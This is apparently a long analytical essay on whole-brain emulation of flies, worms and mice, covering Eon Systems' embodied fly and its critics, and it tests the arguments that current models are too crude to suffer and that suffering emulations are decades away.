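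They also tested the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell in this circuit, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the first group activated the cell strongly, though one might expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. The second group apparently had a weaker effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit the cell. The team got the same result in real flies.

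Across 164 predictions that they could check, 91% were right. This figure needs some care, because 106 types of neuron in it come from a single screen, in which the question was whether activating each type would make the fly extend its proboscis:

| | Fly extended it | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%, so the model's ten correct positive predictions are much more impressive than its overall percentage. Its accuracy on predictions outside this screen was 84%.

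The 91% therefore measures the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions about what particular neurons do, mostly in two circuits. Andregg gave the same number in his announcement, where he wrote that Eon's embodied fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues obtained theirs from a brain model without a body, so it doesn't measure how closely an embodied fly behaves like a real one.

The model's mistakes show what it lacks. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real fly, a neuron can start a movement by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and the model missed a case that probably works this way. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which real flies need in order to extend the proboscis to sugar. When the team disrupted neuropeptide processing in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent.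 The model has no neuropeptides, and it treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells.

Bitter tastes suppress feeding in the model, but this also depends on an assumption. Shiu and colleagues assumed that the transmitter glutamate inhibits neurons, which fits earlier experiments. When they assumed that it excites them, the suppression disappeared. Any argument that treats this response as a sign of aversion therefore depends on one setting, which covers about a quarter of the brain's neurons.

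The model is also much less active than its size suggests. Even when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons (about 0.4%) fired at all. Each run lasted one simulated second, and nothing that happened in one run changed the model for the next.

### How Eon's embodied fly works

In March 2026, Eon Systems connected this brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. The program repeats four steps:

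1. **An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons.** If a leg touches sugar, the program makes sugar-sensing neurons fire. Virtual dust on the antennae activates touch neurons.
2. **The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.** Activity spreads from the sensory neurons through the connectome.
3. **The program reads a few output neurons.** The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding. A few others start grooming.
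4. **Controllers move the body for 15 milliseconds.** Engineers had already trained these controllers to imitate the movements of real flies. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The brain model thus selects an action, and the controllers carry it out. In a living fly, around 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the rough equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon's fly has none of these neurons, as Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out. The article argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video by making the fly groom when dusty, feed when it found sugar and otherwise walk forward.

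Eon compares its method to driving. You can predict a lot about where a car will go from the positions of its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating its engine. That is a reasonable way to study steering, but it leaves out most of what happens inside the car.

Eon was open about most of the gaps. The technical post and Andregg's announcement list these:

- The neurons have no realistic shapes and few of the electrical properties of real ones.
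- Learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger and arousal are largely missing, and the fly can't form long-term memories.
- The fly has only a few senses and behaviours. Vision has little influence on what it does, and its body can't yet carry out an escape.
- The team chose by hand how strongly a stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how strongly an output neuron affects the body.
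- The program reads only a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has more than 1,000.
- Nobody could trace the motor neurons to their muscles, because the original scan didn't include the body.
- The 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours.

### What the digital sphinx shows

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a preprint about a "digital sphinx", a fly body with a worm's brain. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random and left the worm's wiring unchanged. Then they used deep reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for better results, to train an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly body walked very realistically.

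A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. The trained network must have learned most of what it needed from the recordings of real flies that it was rewarded for imitating. So realistic walking isn't evidence that a model contains a working fly brain, at least when engineers have trained another part of the system to walk. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga makes much the same point about random networks as the Carboncopies Foundation made about random signals.

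The experiment doesn't show that the fly connectome is useless. Shiu and colleagues predicted taste and grooming behavior without a trained decoder, and those predictions failed when the team shuffled the connection strengths. Brunton's team also didn't test a random network in place of the worm's. Worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a rhythm that made walking easier to learn.

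The sphinx isn't an exact copy of Eon's method either. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces, but Eon itself describes choosing the connections by hand and training the controllers by imitation. Either way, the walking comes from outside the connectome, so the criticism of the video still applies. But the sphinx can't show whether the connectome chose between feeding and grooming as a fly's brain would.

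The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the video couldn't show this either, because the environment was too simple. There may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so it is hard to tell whether the brain model made any choice. The foundation wants modellers to compare the model's internal activity with that of a living fly, both during a task and when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

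Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model". Andregg instead defended the word "upload", saying there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope replies that by this definition, Shiu and colleagues' brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Every other model that uses real wiring would also count as a partial upload.

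### Fly models with a nerve cord

The map Eon used covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, the Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson describes such maps as "kind of a brain in a vat". Wilson and many colleagues have since mapped a female fly's brain and nerve cord together, and *Nature* published the work on 8 June 2026. Another map covers a male.

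These maps let researchers test how much a fly's wiring can do without trained controllers. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons from the female that keeps all the settings of Shiu and colleagues' model. The aim is to record where the network succeeds and fails without fitting anything.

Muñoz Arias ran both maps and compared them with scrambled versions. In some, connections could go almost anywhere. In others, a neuron's partners could only be swapped for neurons of the same type. In the rest, each neuron kept its partners but its synapse counts were shuffled.

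Sugar on the mouthparts triggered the feeding response, extending the proboscis, in all five runs on each of the two maps. The motor neuron stopped firing when connections could be rewired to any neuron, but kept firing when partners were swapped only with neurons of the same type. So this response depends on which types of neuron connect, not on which individual neurons do. This is useful evidence about how much detail a model needs, although experience might need finer detail than feeding.

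The wiring also produced a reflex in which the leg muscles resisted a push on a joint. This reflex mostly did depend on each neuron's exact partners. It persisted in all 20 versions of the male's body, which had different kinds of motors and artificial muscles, and in 19 of 20 versions of the female's.

Neither fly could stand up, walk on six legs or stay stable in flight. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for walking and flying, which the connectome could steer.

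The results for threats are harder to interpret. When a disc expanded on one side of the walking male model, like an approaching predator, an escape neuron on that side fired more than 110 times a second. A detector that Muñoz Arias had added signalled take-off in every run, but the female model never signalled take-off. Some scrambled networks signalled take-off without any threat, so an escape signal alone is poor evidence that a model is responding to danger.

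Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which had reportedly found its way to a smell only when it had the real wiring. The navigation turned out to come from a rule the programmers had written by hand, which used a single number from the network for "valence", or how attractive or unpleasant the smell was. Such a label describes what the number is used for in the program and isn't evidence of a feeling.

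### Mouse models

Rodent models are larger than the fly models, and their neurons are often more detailed. In 2015 Markram's group published its reconstruction of a small piece of young rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A 2020 Allen Institute model of the mouse's main visual area has about 230,000 neurons. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan reported simulating the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku.

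The wiring of mouse models is less certain than that of fly models, because nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons for errors. Modellers therefore generate plausible connections from what they know about types of neuron. A cortex built this way may have the right number of connections between two types of cell without matching the wiring of any real mouse.

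Even a perfect simulation of the cortex would model only part of the animal. These simulations leave out the midbrain, the brainstem and the body, so they don't model hunger or leg movement. A team that cites a mouse model's neuron count, whether to raise concern or to dismiss it, should also say which parts of the brain those neurons represent.

The main obstacle to simulating a whole mouse brain is a lack of data to put into the model, more than a lack of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running the simulation with fairly simple neurons would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One modern graphics processor is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven of them. These figures leave out the time the processors would spend exchanging data, which can be a serious bottleneck.

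### Measuring fidelity

There is no agreed standard for how faithful an emulation has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation", but their definition only determines which models count as emulations, not how accurate they are. In March 2026, Eon Systems expected to share its own framework in the "medium-term future".

The Carboncopies Foundation suggests some questions a standard might include. Does the digital fly's internal compass work like a real fly's? Does the fly respond differently depending on its internal state? Does it have the memories of a particular individual? For Eon's fly, the answer to at least the last two would be no, given the omissions Eon lists.

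Checking a model's internal activity is also difficult because nobody has complete recordings to compare it with. As of September 2025, researchers had not recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once at single-neuron resolution. In the worm, they had recorded about half of the nervous system. A team can show that part of its model matches the animal, but it has to guess whether the rest does.

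Until there is a standard, teams can at least write down their guesses. Muñoz Arias keeps a register of about 150 numbered assumptions, each with its source and a way to test it. The engineered parts are labelled and can be switched off, and each result comes with a list of those it relied on. An outsider can use a register like this to check whether an escape response came from the wiring or from an added controller.

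## Checking the claim that early models are too crude to suffer

Every brain model leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't show that a model can't suffer. The model has to lack something that suffering depends on. A team that calls its model too crude therefore needs this argument:

1. Suffering requires a certain function.
2. The model doesn't carry out that function, and nothing else in it does the same job.
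3. So the model doesn't suffer.

People who call a model too crude to suffer often skip the first step, which is to use a theory of feeling to identify what suffering requires. For example, a connectome omits the exact delay of each synapse, but nobody has shown that suffering requires exact delays. Mineault observes that most of the simulated game-playing flies whose code he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. This omission is more relevant, because under some theories suffering requires such a loop.

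Some omissions matter very little for predicting behaviour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that Shiu and colleagues' fly model made mostly correct predictions without neuromodulation, internal state or direct electrical links between cells. The model might need some of these features to suffer, but a team would have to say which ones and why.

### Checking a model function by function

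1. Choose a theory of consciousness or suffering and list the functions it requires.
2. For each function, decide what you would expect to see in the running model if the function were there.
3. Run the model and look. A wiring map isn't enough, because a model can contain connections that hardly ever become active.
4. Note whether the function comes from the copied nervous system or from code that engineers added. Evidence about the living animal applies only to the copied part.
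5. Repeat this for rival theories, including ones the team thinks are wrong.

A team that stops after one theory has shown only that its model doesn't suffer if that theory is true.

The lists of functions can build on *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), which draws 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories. These include feedback within the systems that process sensory input and a model of the system's own attention. The paper recommends looking for these properties instead of relying on behaviour, because developers can train a system to behave like a person while it works in a very different way.

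In 2025 Butlin and colleagues published a more formal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, explains that each indicator changes the probability that a system is conscious, and the assessor then considers the whole profile. The 2023 report took computational functionalism as its working assumption. According to Chandaria and colleagues, the 2025 version includes an argument that the method can also work for theories that reject computational functionalism.

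On this method, a missing indicator is evidence against consciousness but not a disproof. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* gives the same advice about any single controversial indicator. Koch writes the calculation in terms of odds. For a missing indicator it is:

new odds = old odds × P(missing if conscious) / P(missing if not conscious)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is conscious, which is odds of 1 to 4. They find that it lacks an indicator of consciousness, and they think this is five times as likely in a system that isn't conscious as in one that is. The odds fall to 1 to 20, or about 5%. A second missing indicator of the same strength would lower the odds to 1 to 100, or about 1%, but only if it were independent of the first. If both are missing because the modellers left out neuromodulators, the second adds almost no evidence, and the estimate should stay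 near 5%. A long list of omissions can therefore look like much stronger evidence than it is.

Koch has two objections to taking such numbers literally. Nobody can check them against results, because we don't independently know any artificial system to be conscious. The indicators also come from research on living brains, and they might not mean the same thing in a machine. Koch accepts that computational functionalism can justify applying the indicators to a machine that preserves the relevant organisation. This would make a faithful emulation one of the easier cases to justify, but a team that calls its model too crude to suffer is saying that the model isn't faithful.

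The method's 14 indicators are also for consciousness in general, and none covers whether an experience feels bad. This is less of a problem for dismissing the risk, since a model that isn't conscious can't suffer.

### The fly model under three theories

The table applies the check to Shiu and colleagues' brain model and to the embodied version that Eon Systems built from it.

| Theory | What it requires | Brain model | Embodied fly |
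|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Specialised systems working in parallel | Probably | Probably |
| | A shared workspace with limited room | Not shown | Not shown |
| | Broadcast of its contents to all the systems | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| | Selection that depends on the system's own state | Mostly missing | Mostly missing |
| Midbrain | One model of the body in its surroundings | No body | Not shown |
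| | Weighting of that model by current needs | Missing | Largely missing |
| Bodily regulation | Bodily conditions to keep within limits | Missing | Largely missing |
| | Chemical signals that change how the brain responds | Missing | Largely missing |

According to global workspace theory, specialised systems compete to put information into a shared space, and information becomes conscious when this space broadcasts it to all of them. The fly model has separate circuits for feeding and grooming, so it probably meets the requirement for parallel systems. But it shows little sign of broadcasting. When its sugar-sensing neurons fire ten times a second, only 45 neurons respond, and even much stronger input activates less than 1% of the brain. In a living fly, as Shiu and colleagues note, the taste of sugar also affects memory circuits, foraging and egg-laying.

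These counts don't rule out a workspace, because a broadcast might need only a few neurons in each region. A team could check which regions respond and whether the activity continues after the taste stops. In people, the widespread activity that workspace theorists associate with awareness appears about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, so the model's one-second runs are long enough to look for something similar.

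The midbrain theory requires a model of the animal in its surroundings that is "weighted by the current needs and state of the agent". Bjorn Merker argues that animals need such a model because they move, and so have to distinguish changes they cause from changes in the world. Shiu and colleagues' model never moves, so it doesn't have to make this distinction. Eon's fly does move, and its movements change what it senses. It also contains the wiring of the fly's internal compass, but Eon Systems doesn't report whether the compass works. The simulated fly doesn't get hungry or tired, so it has hardly any needs that could affect what it does.

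The result is clearest for theories that tie feeling to regulating a body. Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, observe that contemporary theories emphasise embodiment and homeostatic regulation (keeping conditions such as energy and temperature within limits). Eon's fly walks to virtual food and eats it, but Eon doesn't describe any energy store that the food refills.

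Recurrent processing theory is less reassuring. It associates conscious vision with feedback inside the visual system, and Eon's fly includes a visual network with feedback that covers 64 cell types. This meets one of the theory's two indicators, though many ordinary AI systems meet it too. Eon admits that the visual activity barely affects behaviour, but that doesn't help here because the theory is about perception. Butlin and colleagues note, however, that the theory may apply only to vision and may assume other conditions that all humans meet. It also gives no reason to think that anything the fly saw would feel bad.

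### Why missing internal states matter so much

Each neuron in Shiu and colleagues' model has a voltage and an incoming signal, and both fade quickly. In the earlier worked example, only about 0.06 mV of the 4.3 mV rise would remain a tenth of a second after the input arrived. The connections don't change, so the model can stay in a particular state only if activity keeps circulating through loops of neurons.

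A reflex can pull a leg away from something hot and have no further effect. On most functionalist accounts, suffering also changes later behavior, because the creature weighs it against other needs and learns to avoid the cause. The fly model has almost nothing that could produce these changes. It can't learn that a place is dangerous, and it has no hunger to weigh against the danger.

Several accounts that disagree about much else include something like this. The midbrain theory requires needs, and one of Butlin and colleagues' indicators is agency, especially when a system responds flexibly to competing goals. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, include a "flexible value system capable of revaluation and weighing needs" among their hallmarks of it. This agreement is good evidence, but it would be stronger if these researchers had worked independently.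 Ginsburg and Jablonka, like Butlin and colleagues, drew up their list partly by studying existing theories.

A model may still have some internal states, because neurons produce them by firing. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe two types of fly neuron that seem to work like a toggle switch, controlling which information about fly-sized objects gets through. Neurons linked to aggression connect to this switch, and experiments confirmed that aggressive behaviour depends on the switch. A model built from the whole wiring map would contain all these neurons, and it might be in something like an aggressive state for as long as a modeller kept the aggression neurons firing. A team should therefore say which internal states its model lacks, and check what happens when it activates the neurons that produce the others.

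### CyberChild

Rodney Cotterill's simulated infant, CyberChild, shows that a model can have few neurons without being crude. Sandberg has compared it with much larger simulations, including a 2009 model of a generic piece of cortex that had 22 million neurons and produced some realistic rhythms. Eugene Izhikevich ran another with 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, but its connections were random.

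CyberChild worried Sandberg because, unlike these two, it was organised like an animal, even with only 21 neurons in each region. If suffering depends on how the parts of a brain that handle sensing, needs and action affect one another, a tiny model could copy that pattern while leaving out nearly all the neurons.

This doesn't show that CyberChild suffered. A region with 21 neurons can't hold a detailed map of the surroundings or many memories, so the model wouldn't meet the criteria of theories that require them. Cotterill also didn't copy CyberChild from a real infant's brain, so the fact that infants suffer is little evidence that CyberChild did. But dismissing it only because it was small would overlook the feature that made it worrying.

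### Theories that very small systems satisfy

Some theories seem to imply that almost everything is conscious. According to *AI and Consciousness*, integrated information theory implies that some current AI systems are at least slightly conscious. Bostrom and Shulman think that many existing theories, taken literally, suggest the same about very simple physical systems or programs.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) applies global workspace theory to the news. Reporters investigate many stories in parallel, the stories compete for airtime, and broadcasters send the winners to a large audience that remembers and acts on them. Stock exchanges similarly broadcast prices to many trading programs. One speaker asks whether news reports and stock exchanges are really conscious. The other doesn't know but thinks we should take the possibility seriously. If that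 is right, it is hard to dismiss a model of a whole fly brain as too crude.

Most people will reply that a theory which makes a stock exchange conscious must be wrong, or at least incomplete. This is reasonable, and Bostrom and Shulman also say that these theories or readings of them could be wrong. But the reply doesn't undermine the check, because a workspace could be necessary for consciousness even if it isn't enough, as the stock exchange example suggests. In that case, a model without a workspace isn't conscious.

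Still, an undemanding theory can account for most of the remaining risk even if it is unlikely to be true. Suppose someone gives 90% of their confidence to theories on which a fly model has a 1% chance of suffering, and 10% to a theory on which it has a 50% chance. Their overall estimate should be:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or about 6%

Most of this total comes from the undemanding theory. If they gave that theory only 1% of their confidence, the total would fall to about 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a team needs to decide how unlikely such a theory is and can't ignore it just because it sounds odd.

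Another possible reply is that very small systems are conscious, but only slightly. This fits Bostrom and Shulman's view that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation. But they also think that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If so, a team that runs a simple model millions of times can't dismiss the total just because each run matters very little.

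### A faulty copy might feel something else

If a model is a bad copy of a fly, there is less reason to think it has a fly's experiences, but that doesn't show that it has no experiences at all. Sandberg told Ars Technica that software might be capable of "something like suffering, or something even worse". He has also discussed damaged emulations as one of the ethical problems.

A small error can change what a circuit does without stopping it from working, as the fly model's dependence on one assumption about glutamate shows. In a more complete model, a similar error might remove the signals that normally end a response to injury, so the response would continue indefinitely. If the original response felt bad, the prolonged one might feel worse.

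The strength of this objection depends on the type of error. A model that has every function a theory requires, but with some settings wrong, might have distorted experiences, while one that lacks those functions altogether shouldn't have any experiences on that theory. Most random errors in a complicated system probably impair it rather than give it new abilities. Current fly models mainly lack functions, so the objection is weak in their case. It will become stronger as modellers add the missing parts, and may be strongest when a model is nearly finished but still badly tuned.

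Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a cautious default for judging how to treat virtual animals, which he calls the "principle of analogy". According to BioEdge, the principle is that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a model too crude to suffer, though Sandberg allows for evidence that it is.

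One sign he would accept is electrical activity unlike the real animal's. The fly model clearly shows this sign, because it is silent without input, while a living fly's brain is active even at rest. A faulty copy could in principle show this sign and still feel something, so it works best alongside a check of the functions. His other sign is activity resembling an epileptic seizure. A team that relies on it should check every run, since a model that has a seizure in one run might work normally in the next.

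### Replacing animals in pain research

One purpose of brain emulation is to replace laboratory animals. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect emulation as "the ideal lab animal". It asks whether an experiment too painful for a living animal might also be too painful for a software copy.

This creates a conflict for teams that want to use emulations to study pain:

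1. To replace animals, a model must correctly predict how they will respond to injuries and to new painkillers.
2. To do this reliably, it must reproduce the processing that the injuries and drugs affect.
3. If functionalism is true and this processing is what makes pain feel bad, the model's pain would feel bad too.
4. So a team can't claim that its model is good enough to replace animals in this research and also that it is too crude to suffer.

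One reply is that researchers can model nociception without the rest of the brain. A model of the nerves in a paw and part of the spinal cord might predict whether a drug stops nociceptive signals from reaching the brain. It would be useful, and it would feel nothing according to nearly every theory of consciousness.

This reply works for drugs that block the signal, but less well for drugs that change how much pain bothers someone. People who take morphine sometimes say they still notice the pain but mind it less. To predict this effect in an animal, a model would probably need whatever makes the animal mind the pain. The same is true of research on the distress that accompanies chronic pain.

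A team could instead train a program to predict the results without copying the processes that produce them. This would technically be a simulation, not an emulation, and it would give less reason to expect suffering. But it might fail on drugs that work in new ways, which are the drugs for which researchers most need a replacement for animals.

Sandberg's virtual painkillers don't solve the problem either. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recommended treating emulated animals in ways that avoid pain. Researchers studying memory or movement could leave out the pain signals, but those studying pain usually need them.

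Giving up the model can also cause harm. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) warns of serious risks both in treating an AI system as able to suffer when it can't and in failing to do so when it can. If a team abandons a harmless model because it might suffer, the team may go back to using living mice, which almost certainly suffer. So the possibility that a model feels pain isn't reason enough to abandon it. But when a team tells funders that its model can replace animals in pain studies and tells an ethics board that the model is too crude to suffer, the board should ask which parts of pain the model reproduces.

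### Which models the claim covers

The claim is fairly strong for Shiu and colleagues' brain model and for Eon's embodied fly. It is about as strong for the model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, because adding a nerve cord while keeping the same simple neurons doesn't give the model needs or moods. It also applies to current worm models, which don't learn and have no neuromodulators.

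Mouse cortex simulations are harder to judge. They have no body or midbrain, so they don't meet the criteria of the midbrain theory or of theories about bodily regulation. But workspace theorists emphasise widespread activity in the cortex, which these simulations include. A team using the nine-million-neuron model should test for broadcast before claiming that the model is too crude to suffer under that theory.

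How long the claim will continue to cover fly models depends on what feeling requires:

| If feeling requires | Additions that would end the cover |
|---|---|
| A global workspace | Signals that compete for limited room and then spread to systems across the brain, with the model's own state affecting which signals win |
| A midbrain-like system | A working sense of the body and its position, combined with needs such as hunger |
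| Bodily regulation | Conditions the model must keep within limits, and neuromodulators that change its responses when it fails |
| Any inner state that harm causes and that drives avoidance | None, because present models arguably have one already |

Modellers have begun to fill some of the gaps. In November 2026, *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* introduced a fly model that learns about smells. A team can no longer say that this model is too crude because it can't learn. But learning alone doesn't meet the requirements of any of the first three theories in the table, and even single neurons can learn. The next check is whether learning about a smell changes only the model's response to that smell, or also how it chooses between other options.

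## Checking the claim that the problem is decades away

People who say that suffering emulations are decades away usually mean both that nobody will build one for a long time and that nobody needs to do anything about the problem until then. The second claim could be wrong even if the first is right, because a problem that will arrive in thirty years is already urgent if solving it takes twenty-nine. A team that uses this argument has to defend both claims.

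### Which milestone to forecast

If functionalism is right and suffering depends on certain functions, the event to forecast is the first model with those functions, whichever animal it copies. "Decades away" often refers to a human upload, which would need about 86 billion simulated neurons and one person's memories. A fly model with needs, learning and a working sense of its own body would require neither, and on some theories it could suffer.

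Forecasts about small animals are therefore the most useful. Schons gives one for the "biologically faithful" emulation described earlier, which must also have connections that grow and disappear. Today's fly models fall well short of this standard, and the features they lack are much of the reason for calling them too crude to suffer. That reason will no longer apply by roughly the date of the first faithful insect emulation.

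The problem could arise sooner, because modellers can write hunger or a learning rule into a program by hand without accurately copying a real fly. It could also arise later, if suffering depends on something that Schons's standard leaves out.

### How past forecasts turned out

In the Harvard Political Review interview quoted earlier, OpenWorm's Stephen Larson guessed that a virtual fly would take about two decades, barring a huge increase in funding or a spectacular breakthrough. The article is undated, but it probably appeared in spring 2015, because a Harvard Political Review index lists it next to a guide to a British general election that was expected to produce another hung parliament. That would put Larson's guess at about 2035.

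Larson had in mind drawing the wiring diagram, collecting the biological data and developing the modelling techniques. The first complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain came out in October 2024, less than halfway through the two decades. Shiu and colleagues' brain model appeared the same year.

The other two jobs are far from finished. Researchers have recorded only about 1% of a fly's neurons at once, and the 2024 model has no body, learning or hormones. Larson wanted OpenWorm's worm to become a "virtual research animal", so the term "virtual fly" presumably meant something similar. By that standard, it is too early to fully judge the forecast. It was too pessimistic about the wiring, but may prove roughly right or too optimistic about the rest.

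Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap mainly forecast computing power. They estimated that if Moore's law continued, the hardware to run a human brain as a network of spiking neurons would exist by 2019, and the hardware for a more detailed electrical model by 2033. The 2019 estimate was somewhat early. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, but the simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain and had only about 600 synapses per neuron.

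Hardware did not hold back models of the smaller animals either, but modellers lacked the data to set the neurons' properties. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than enough for a worm.

A median date of 2064 for human brain emulation comes from a later paper by Sandberg alone, not from the roadmap. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation arrives when the last of three requirements does:

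T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

He drew each date at random from a range he considered plausible and repeated this 100,000 times. For hardware, he varied the level of detail an emulation needs, the project's budget and the future price of computing. For scanning, he assumed that serious work would start within 30 years and take roughly another decade. He gave neuroscience the widest range, because nobody knows how hard it is to turn a scan into a working model.

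In the runs that succeeded, a quarter of the dates fell before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. With an older set of data on computing prices, the median was 2059. Sandberg says readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

The model's account of warning time is more useful than its median. In 56% of runs, hardware arrived last. Society would then get plenty of warning, because researchers would successfully emulate small animals while waiting for computers big enough to emulate a human. In 35% of runs, neuroscience arrived last, and a breakthrough could come suddenly, long after outsiders had decided the field was going nowhere.

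The second pattern applies to flies, because a modern laptop can already run a brain of that size and only data and understanding are missing. Emulations of small animals would serve as a warning about human uploads, but they might also be the first to suffer, and nothing comparable would give a warning about them.

Other projects have been too optimistic. The Blue Brain Project aimed to simulate a rodent brain and published models of parts of one, including a model with about 4.2 million neurons. The Human Brain Project later took up related goals, with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Schons credits this work with useful tools and data but says that several of the original goals proved harder than expected. Researchers have been trying to simulate the worm for over 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, and nobody has finished.

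Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Within two years, new software had made the proofreading estimate look far too high.

This record is too small and uneven to justify a general correction such as "add twenty years", but it suggests that forecasters have underestimated progress in mapping and overestimated how quickly a map would lead to a working emulation. Someone who cites the unfinished worm emulation as proof that fly models will stay crude is considering only the overestimates and ignoring how often mapping has progressed faster than expected.

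### Current forecasts and the interests behind them

Schons thinks a well-validated insect-sized emulation could be ready in three to eight years, given at least $100 million. If the money had been available when the guide was published in October 2025, that would mean 2028 to 2033. The guide's optimistic dates are the mid-2030s for a mouse brain and the late 2040s for a human brain. A more conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human.

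The insect forecast is least certain about the features that matter most for suffering. Schons's budget of about $100 million, including a 20% buffer, covers wiring maps, recordings and a virtual body. For the full growth and pruning of connections, and for interacting chemical modulators, it has only a question mark and the words "highly uncertain - no guess". An insect emulation could therefore be built by the forecast date with accurate wiring and activity but without the internal states that many theories of suffering require.

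Schons also has reasons to prefer early dates. The guide is meant to attract talent and funders to the field, and Schons runs a consultancy that works on related technology. The guide draws on a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, which the Fieldcrest Foundation funded. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the survey, now works for Eon Systems. None of this makes the dates wrong, and Schons is open about how uncertain they are.

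Eon wants to emulate a mouse within two years. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that researchers expect mapping the mouse brain's wiring alone to take another 10 to 15 years. If so, Eon would have to work without a complete map, and its result would be hard to call a faithful emulation. A short deadline helps a start-up attract investors, but a company that gives them this deadline can't also tell an ethics board that mouse emulations are decades away.

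The largest sample of opinion comes from outside the field of brain emulation. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They emailed experts on how the brain stores memories and people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses from 4,103 working addresses, or about 8%. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human.

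| Forecast | Worm | Insect | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's 2014 model, median | No date | No date | No date | 2064, if ever |
| Larson, about 2015 | No date | About 2035 | No date | No date |
| Neuroscientists in 2024, 10% confident | 2035 | Not asked | 2045 | 2075 |
| Neuroscientists in 2024, 50% confident | 2045 | Not asked | 2065 | 2125 |
| Neuroscientists in 2024, 90% confident | 2055 | Not asked | 2095 | 2200 |
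| Schons, optimistic | No date | 2028–2033 | Mid-2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | No date | No date | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

The survey's median estimates seem to contradict Schons, since the neuroscientists expect a worm emulation more than a decade after Schons expects an insect one. This is partly because the neuroscientists were answering a harder question. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version". A model could fall well short of that and still have the functions that suffering depends on.

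The low response rate is a weakness, although the invitations didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to reply. Respondents also had to choose from a short list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, which makes the median date for human emulation imprecise. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving people for possible revival. This might explain why they asked these questions, but the late dates do little to serve the foundation's interest.

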